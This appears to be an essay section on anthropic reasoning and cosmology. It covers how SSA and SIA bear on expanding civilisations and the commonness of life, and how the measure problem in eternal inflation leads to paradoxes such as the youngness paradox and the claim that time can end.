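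If we use SSA with a reference class of observers in untouched galaxies, the fact that our galaxy is still untouched is not evidence that launches are extremely rare. Every observer in that class finds her galaxy untouched, whether 1 percent of the universe is full or 99.999 percent, so she can learn nothing about f from her surroundings as long as some untouched galaxies remain.

SIA also takes into account how many such observers there are. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise at a rate proportional to λ. Their number is then proportional to

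λ(1 − f) = λe^(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed and the starting date. This is largest when kλ = 1, which makes the filled fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. At a tenth of that launch rate, there would be only a quarter as many observers like us, because few civilisations would arise. If 99.9 percent of the universe were full, there would be about 2 percent as many, because there would be so little room left.

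A prediction also depends on the prior probability of each launch rate, so the figure of 63 percent is not one by itself. Olson starts with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude of the launch rate, and the resulting formula makes every filled fraction from 0 to 100 percent equally probable.

The assumption that more launches mean more civilisations like ours matters even more. If λ were higher only because a larger share of civilisations launched probes, no extra observers would make up for the lost space, and SIA would favour a nearly empty universe.

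In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) let q be the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand, and they are very unsure how often civilisations at our stage arise. Under SIA, they then divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, and that of each expansion speed v by v³. If speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light seemed equally likely before, the slower one is now favoured by 729 to 1, because slow expansion leaves more room for people like us. Low values of q also gain probability, which makes it more likely that civilisations like ours die out before they can expand.

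Olson and Ord treat the result about speed as a test. If engineers find that spacecraft can travel between galaxies at close to the speed of light, either the model of expanding civilisations or SIA is probably wrong.

### Olum's conflict

If some civilisations fill galaxies, it may seem strange that we don't belong to one. Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, estimates that our galaxy has a billion planets suitable for colonists. With ten billion people on each, a galaxy-wide civilisation would have 10¹⁹ members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if just 10 percent of civilisations were that large, only about one observer in a hundred million would live outside them. Some civilisations might fill millions of galaxies, which would make our situation rarer still.

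Olum considers several ways to avoid the conflict:

- We might be typical among civilisations instead of individuals. Olum compares us to volunteers in an experiment who will join groups of 10 or 1,000, with equal numbers of each kind of group. A volunteer should expect to be in a large group, and talking it over with the rest of her group does not change that.
- Members of large civilisations might have stopped wondering about this question long ago, so perhaps we should not count them. Olum replies that we would then also have to leave out observers who have already discovered a particle we are still looking for. Our own failure to find it would tell us nothing.
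- Almost no civilisations might become large. The share would have to be below about one in a billion, which would require, for example, nine separate obstacles that each stop nine civilisations out of ten.
- The universe might be finite and contain only a handful of civilisations.
- Colonising a galaxy might be impossible, or an advanced civilisation might consist of a single mind.

Olum thinks a combination of obstacles may be the best explanation, but still finds it a stretch.

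Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, objects to the typicality assumption itself when the reference class contains every observer. The assumption makes a theory less probable the more observers the theory predicts, and at its limit it leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being. Evidence could hardly overturn that belief, because if astronomers reported a galaxy-wide society, someone who reasoned this way would find it easier to believe that scientists everywhere had faked the data.

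A narrower reference class avoids the conflict, as it did for the imagined inhabitants of Jupiter. We have never had to wonder whether our civilisation spans the galaxy, so we have no reason to compare ourselves with observers who know that theirs does. But if we exclude those observers, we can no longer use the small size of our civilisation as evidence that few others grow large.

### What our existence can tell us about life elsewhere

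*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule called full indexical conditioning. An observer takes the probability, under a given theory, that someone with exactly her memories exists. She then multiplies it by the probability that a random draw from all observers would pick her. If the theory predicts more observers, the first probability is higher and the second is lower, so population size largely cancels out.

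Let N be the number of suitable planets, θ the chance that life starts on any one of them, and φ the chance that life, once started, leads to observers. The likelihood of her evidence is then proportional to

1 − (1 − θφ)^N,

which is the probability that at least one planet has observers. With a million planets, it is nearly 1 if θφ is one in a thousand, 0.63 if it is one in a million, and only 0.001 if it is one in a billion. As in the earlier example of Earth-like planets, our existence therefore counts only against values of θφ well below 1/N.

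Without the random draw, the rule would give results much like those of SIA. An observer who started with a prior spread over many orders of magnitude could conclude, merely from existing, that life almost certainly starts on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Brewer and colleagues consider that conclusion presumptuous.

They also consider that life apparently began on Earth within about half a billion years. If planets stay habitable for ten billion years, then by their formula this early start favours a rate of two origins per billion years over an extremely low rate by only about seven to one, provided the low rate still produces life somewhere. When life starts so rarely that most planets never have any, the few successful starts are spread evenly over the ten billion years, so about one in twenty happens in the first half billion, and ours could easily be one of them.

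The type of star we orbit may also be a clue to where observers live. Red dwarfs, which are small and dim, far outnumber stars like the Sun. If 99 percent of observers lived around red dwarfs, we would have had a 1 percent chance of finding ourselves near a Sun-like star, compared with 50 percent if observers were evenly divided between the two. This is evidence against red dwarfs hosting the great majority of observers, although they could still host about as many as Sun-like stars do. If red dwarfs have few observers, it is less surprising that we appeared so early, and Hanson and colleagues' argument for grabby civilisations is somewhat weaker.

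The inference needs a reference class that includes observers near red dwarfs. Such a class seems easier to defend than one that includes members of galaxy-wide civilisations, since people studied the sky long before they knew what kind of star the Sun was.

### Observations that would change the estimate

A second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence that life is common than our own. Scientists could choose a world before they knew whether it had life, whereas nobody chose the Earth in this way. Suppose life starts on either one suitable world in ten or one in ten billion. If scientists chose a suitable world like this and then found life there, the odds would shift by a factor of a billion towards the first hypothesis.

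The discovery would be much weaker evidence if a meteorite could have carried life from one world to the other, since life on both might then have a single origin. It would also be evidence only about θ, so simple life could be common while observers remained extremely rare. To apply the result beyond our horizon, we would have to assume that planets and chemistry are similar there.

Finding a lifeless world would shift the odds much less. Each such finding is nine tenths as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so scientists would have to search 44 suitable worlds without finding life before the odds favoured rare life by 100 to 1.

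Surveys of distant galaxies can test the idea of expanding civilisations more directly. Olson and Ord calculate the effect of a survey that should detect a fraction s of visible civilisations but finds none. Under SIA, the prior probability of each speed is then divided by v³ + s(1 − v³) instead of v³. The odds of 729 to 1 for a speed of 0.1 over one of 0.9 fall to about 67 to 1 if s is 1 percent, 1.7 to 1 if s is 50 percent, and even odds if the survey is complete. Slow civilisations should be visible in large numbers, so not finding them counts against slow expansion. In their model, the survey would not change the estimate of q, however many civilisations it found.

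One infrared survey has looked for galaxies that give off large amounts of waste heat from technology. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that the survey found no obvious cases, but notes that machines could also spread without producing so much heat. Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes might be subtle. In that case, astronomers could look for large circular arcs on the sky, where occupied space borders empty space.

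If the model by Hanson and colleagues is right, a radio message from a quiet civilisation around a nearby star would be strong evidence that civilisations like ours almost never spread across the universe. With their middle value of n, we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand become grabby. We should expect one to be active there now only if the share is below one in ten million, assuming that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years.

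## Counting observers in an infinite universe

Estimates of how common life is and predictions of the cosmological constant both rely on fractions, such as the share of observers who see a small constant. If there are infinitely many observers, these fractions have no fixed value.

Suppose infinitely many observers see red and infinitely many see blue. We can list them alternately:

R₁, B₁, R₂, B₂, R₃, B₃, ...

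However far we count, about half of them see red. But we can also list the same observers with two reds for every blue:

R₁, R₂, B₁, R₃, R₄, B₂, ...

Every observer still appears exactly once, because neither colour ever runs out, but now two thirds of the observers on the list see red. We can get any other fraction by changing the order.

Treating all observers alike, so that shuffling them doesn't change anyone's probabilities, does not avoid the problem. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016) shows that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose every third observer in an endless line sees red. Then exactly one of these three observers sees red: me, the next one, or the one after that. Treating everyone alike makes the three possibilities equally probable, so my chance of seeing red is 1/3. But the same observers can be rearranged so that every second one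 sees red, and the same reasoning then makes my chance 1/2.

### Counting within a growing ball

Where space is uniform, we can count observers in a natural order, outward from any point. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an endless plain with black and white houses in a chessboard pattern. Each house has one occupant, who has never been outside. As a circle around any point grows, the fraction of occupants inside it who live in black houses approaches 1/2. In three dimensions, we can use a growing ball in the same way.

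We could still count in other orders, but to get a different fraction we would have to jump around the plain in ever larger leaps. Dorr and Arntzenius think it reasonable to prefer the simpler method.

When space is less uniform, there may be more than one simple way to count observers. Suppose a wall crosses an endless road, with houses 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting residents over equal distances on each side puts 100/101 of them in the west, while counting equal numbers of houses on each side puts half of them there.

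In relativity, the method does not work for spacetime as a whole, because the closest equivalent of a four-dimensional ball generally extends without limit and can contain infinitely many observers.

### Eternal inflation and the measure problem

In many theories of inflation, the energy that drives the expansion is unstable and decays in some places. Each decay produces a pocket universe, where inflation stops and ordinary matter can form. If the space between the pockets grows faster than decay uses it up, inflation continues somewhere forever. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (Guth and Vanchurin, 2011) reports that almost all models of inflation seem to lead to this result. According to *Making predictions in the multiverse* (Freivogel, 2011), even a finite starting region would produce infinitely many pockets, each infinite in size.

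In an infinite universe, everything that can happen happens infinitely often. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010), Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues ask how winning the lottery can be unlikely if infinitely many people win it and infinitely many lose. To answer such questions, cosmologists need a measure, a rule for assigning relative frequencies to outcomes that each occur infinitely often. The measure problem is that different rules give different answers and no established theory determines which to use.

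Most measures start with a finite region and let it grow. For an ordinary ball, the exact position of the edge soon stops mattering, because a surface layer of fixed thickness makes up a shrinking share of the volume. But an inflating universe grows exponentially. If its volume doubles every minute, about half of all the events up to any given moment happened in the last minute. As *Holographic multiverse and the measure problem* (2011) points out, most events are therefore close to the region's edge, or cutoff, so the probabilities depend on exactly where we draw it.

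### The youngness paradox

The most obvious rule is to start clocks throughout a finite region and let them drift with the expansion. We count everything that happens before the clocks reach a time t, then let t grow without limit. The fractions of events of each kind approach definite values that don't depend on the starting region.

Those values are absurd. New pockets form at an exponentially increasing rate, so at any cutoff the young ones vastly outnumber the old. People who live 13.7 billion years after their pocket formed are counted only if it formed at least 13.7 billion years before the cutoff. For people who live after only 13 billion years, the pocket can have formed 0.7 billion years later, when there were far more pockets. If inflating space grows by a factor of e every 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the number of pockets grows by a factor of roughly e^(10⁶⁰) in 0.7 billion years. Freivogel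 gives the same figure for how much more likely we would be to live at 13 billion years than at 13.7 billion.

This result is called the youngness paradox. Guth and Vanchurin cite physicist Max Tegmark's calculation that, under this rule, the chance of finding the microwave background colder than three degrees above absolute zero would be 10^(−10⁵⁶), though we measure it at 2.7 degrees. Nearly all observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance while their pocket is still lethally hot.

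A different clock nearly removes the bias. Scale factor time advances by one unit whenever the surrounding space stretches by a factor of e, so regions that inflate quickly also reach the cutoff sooner. Space around us has stretched by only about 5 percent in the past 0.7 billion years, so, other things being equal, people living at 13 billion years would outnumber those at 13.7 billion by about 16 percent. But Bousso and colleagues note that this clock is hard to define where space is not expanding, as in the clouds of dark matter around galaxies.

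### Counting within one horizon

In *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*, Bousso proposed counting only what lies within a single observer's reach, a rule that needs no universal clock. The motivation comes from black holes. If the information in a collapsing star survives in the radiation that the black hole later emits, there are two copies of it, one inside the hole and one outside. Quantum theory forbids such copying, but no past light cone contains both copies, so nobody could observe the violation. Bousso and others conclude that a theory should describe only what one observer could observe, and that describing more leads to contradictions. The infinities of eternal inflation come from adding up regions that can never exchange signals, so they mostly disappear under this restriction.

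*The Entropic Landscape* (2010) defines the two main versions of the rule. Both start with a single path through spacetime, such as the history of one particle.

- The causal patch contains every event from which a signal could ever reach the path. For a path through our galaxy, the patch now extends to the event horizon.
- The causal diamond contains only the part of the patch that a signal could reach from the point where inflation ended on the path. It starts as a point, grows at the speed of light, and eventually runs up against the event horizon.

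Cosmologists then average over the histories that such a path could have. Bousso gives an example with three kinds of space, A, B and Z. A always decays to B. B usually decays to Z but has a small chance of returning to A. Z never decays. If the chance of returning to A is 10 percent, the expected shares of the path's transitions are as follows.

| Starting point | Transitions into A | Into B | Into Z |
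|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 percent | 50 percent | 45 percent |
| B | 9 percent | 9 percent | 82 percent |

To find what a typical observer will see, Bousso multiplies each share by an estimate of how many observers the diamond would contain in that kind of space. The answer can depend on where the path starts, a dependence the time cutoffs avoid. Bousso does not consider this an objection, because we have no reason to expect the starting point to be irrelevant.

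The horizon rules avoid the youngness paradox because new space beyond the horizon adds nothing to the count. They also help explain the cosmological constant. Once the constant dominates, expansion rapidly carries matter out of the patch. If this happened long before observers evolved, the patch would contain few of them. Much smaller constants would avoid the problem, but they should be rarer. We should therefore expect to live around the time the constant starts to dominate, as we do. Bousso and colleagues call this the most important success of the causal patch.

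The rules do not remove every infinity. Freivogel notes that some paths enter regions with no cosmological constant, where a diamond can contain infinitely many observers. The measure leaves those paths out.

### Axions and the amount of dark matter

Baryakhtar, Cyncynates and Henry (2026), in *Axiverse Lampposts*, use the causal diamond to study axions, hypothetical light particles that could make up dark matter. String theory suggests there may be tens or hundreds of kinds. How much dark matter each kind produces depends on the value its field had during inflation, which can vary between regions. Many kinds would typically produce far more than we observe, so Baryakhtar and colleagues calculate what share of observers would find no more dark matter than we do.

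Let ζ be the ratio of dark matter to ordinary matter, which is about 5 in our universe. At late times, the size of the causal diamond and the total mass inside it depend only on the cosmological constant, which is held fixed. Ordinary matter makes up a fraction 1/(1 + ζ) of that mass, so raising ζ from 5 to 11 halves the amount of ordinary matter. The calculation assumes that a given amount of ordinary matter produces the same number of observers whenever ζ is between 2.5 and 100, and none outside that range, because galaxies or stars would not form properly. Within the range, the number of observers is therefore proportional to 1/(1 + ζ).

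If there are N kinds of axion and each could easily produce too much dark matter, the share of observers who find no more than we do is

∫ ζ^((N−2)/2)/(1 + ζ) dζ from 2.5 to 5, divided by the same integral from 2.5 to 100.

The table also shows the result without the factor of 1/(1 + ζ), which comes from the diamond.

| Kinds of axion | Share with the causal diamond | Share without the factor |
|---|---|---|
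| 1 | 30 percent | 8 percent |
| 2 | 16 percent | 3 percent |
| 3 | 6 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 4 | 2 percent | 0.2 percent |

Baryakhtar and colleagues point out that the steep decline hardly depends on how one weights observers. The total amount of dark matter is small only if every kind of axion starts near the value that produces none, which becomes less likely with each additional kind. The individual figures do depend on the weighting, however. With one kind of axion, our universe looks quite ordinary under the causal diamond and somewhat unusual without it.

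The number of axions that matter also depends on inflation. If inflation happened at low energy and lasted long enough, the heavier axions would have settled close to the value that produces no dark matter. A theory with many axions could then fit our observations much more easily.

### Whether a cutoff means that time can end

Bousso and colleagues conclude that time itself can end, because of a consequence that all these cutoffs share. Suppose every observer is born just before her watch shows one o'clock and dies just after it shows two. Each lives long enough to see both times, but any cutoff falls between one and two o'clock for some observers. If N₁ observers see one o'clock before the cutoff and N₂ also see two o'clock before it, a fraction 1 − N₂/N₁ of the first group see only one o'clock. If probabilities are relative frequencies within the cutoff, this fraction is an observer's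 chance of not reaching two o'clock, although nothing in her surroundings would kill her.

Moving the cutoff later does not help, because in an exponentially growing universe the fraction of observers who run into it stays the same. With the causal patch, time ends for anyone who crosses its edge, and we have a 50 percent chance of doing so within 3.7 billion years. With scale factor time, the figure is about 3.3 billion years.

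One objection is that the interrupted lives are just a side effect of the counting. If we listed all the watches made on Earth up to today, some would have shown one o'clock but not yet two, and we would not conclude that time was about to end for them. Bousso and colleagues reply that only finitely many watches will ever exist on Earth, so there is a complete set to compare our list with. In eternal inflation, the complete set is infinite and has no definite frequencies, so they argue that the cutoff defines the set of possible events instead of sampling it. They say one can avoid their conclusion only by denying that inflation is eternal, that a geometric cutoff defines probabilities, or that probabilities are relative frequencies.

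Guth and Vanchurin reply that one can accept all three without concluding that time ends. Mathematicians define the whole numbers by a starting point and a rule for getting the next one, and physicists could define an infinite universe in the same way, without a cutoff. They would need the cutoff only to calculate frequencies as a limit. However large N is, about half of the whole numbers up to N have doubles larger than N, but every whole number can still be doubled.

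The two sides also disagree about a thought experiment by Guth and Vanchurin. A fair coin decides which of two volunteers sleeps for a minute and which sleeps for an hour. Many pairs of volunteers do this throughout a universe that triples in size every 59 minutes. Before any late cutoff, there are three awakenings from short naps for every one from a long nap, because many long naps are still going on at the cutoff. A volunteer who wakes without knowing the time should therefore be 75 percent confident that she had the short nap, although she was only 50 percent confident before she fell asleep that she would get it.

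This makes sense if time can end, because some of the long sleepers never wake, so waking up is evidence of a short nap. Guth and Vanchurin insist that everyone wakes. They say the odds change because people wake in a different order from their coin flips, which regroups an infinite list as we did with the red and blue observers. They call this effect time-delay bias and admit that it is counterintuitive. The effect would be far too small to notice with scale factor time.

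*Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) describes a similar shift, in which an observer's probability of having a blue card rises from 1/3 to 1/2 between 12:00 and 12:30. It adds that instead of concluding that time will end, one could equally well conclude that inflation is not eternal, or that the universe is a simulation on a finite computer.

Guth and Vanchurin seem right that a method of counting gives us no reason to expect time to end. But they claim only that their approach is consistent, and they know of no physical mechanism that would make it correct. If the volunteer was certain to wake up and has learned nothing else, she has good reason to keep her estimate at 50 percent and to doubt any measure that implies a different number.

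### Weights as prior probabilities

Dorr and Arntzenius think it is a mistake to look for a single correct measure. They treat the choice as part of an observer's prior probabilities, which include how likely she is to be in each place if a given theory is true. When several simple measures are available, she should average them:

P(I have property F | H) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(F).

Here μᵢ(F) is the fraction of observers with property F according to measure i, averaged over any uncertainty that hypothesis H leaves open. The weights wᵢ add to 1 and are generally larger for simpler measures. If a resident of the uneven road gives equal weight to the two ways of counting, she is about 75 percent confident that she lives in the west.

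With this approach, absurd measures are much less of a problem for a theory. Suppose two measures have equal weight, and our evidence has a probability of almost zero under one and 0.2 under the other. The average is 0.1, so including the bad measure only halves the theory's likelihood. Once we update on the evidence, almost all the weight goes to the other measure. Our evidence would count strongly against eternal inflation only if it were extremely improbable under every simple measure, and Dorr and Arntzenius say that nobody has shown this. They therefore reject the physicist Paul Steinhardt's complaint that inflation predicts nothing if it needs a measure.

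They also see no need for a hidden fact about which measure nature uses, as Tegmark has suggested. The weights describe reasonable starting opinions. This fits how cosmologists already work, since they usually try another measure when one gives absurd results. But "simple" is too vague to fix the weights exactly. This would not matter if the evidence ruled out all but one simple measure, but until it does, two people could agree on the physics and the evidence and still expect different things.

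### Whether distant regions should matter

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) suggests setting the problem of infinity aside for now. The approach applies the at-least-once rule to all of an observer's memories, and Neal admits that it fails in an infinite universe, where those memories are certain to occur somewhere. But a finite universe would have to be extraordinarily large before it was likely to contain two people with exactly the same memories. Neal estimates that even 10⁶⁰⁰ universes with a total of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ observers would be far too few.

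Neal doubts that what we infer about our own surroundings could depend crucially on whether the universe is infinite or only unimaginably vast, since we have had no contact with the regions that make the difference. Future contact would change little. An immortal who kept receiving news from farther away would need more memory to store it, and a universe would then have to be even larger to contain her duplicate.

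Dorr and Arntzenius call it "patently unreasonable" to ignore the possibility of such a large universe. They have a point, since a theory does not become less likely just because it makes probabilities hard to calculate. But Neal's argument is persuasive about local questions. A physicist who finds how fast particles decay in a bottle should get the same answer whether space is infinite or ends a trillion light years away, and any acceptable measure should be consistent with that.

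The argument is much less helpful if the cosmological constant or the amount of dark matter varies from region to region. To predict what we should find, we then need to know how common each value is among observers, most of whom live in regions we will never see. If there are infinitely many observers, the prediction depends on the measure used to count them, and we can compare it only with the values in our own region.
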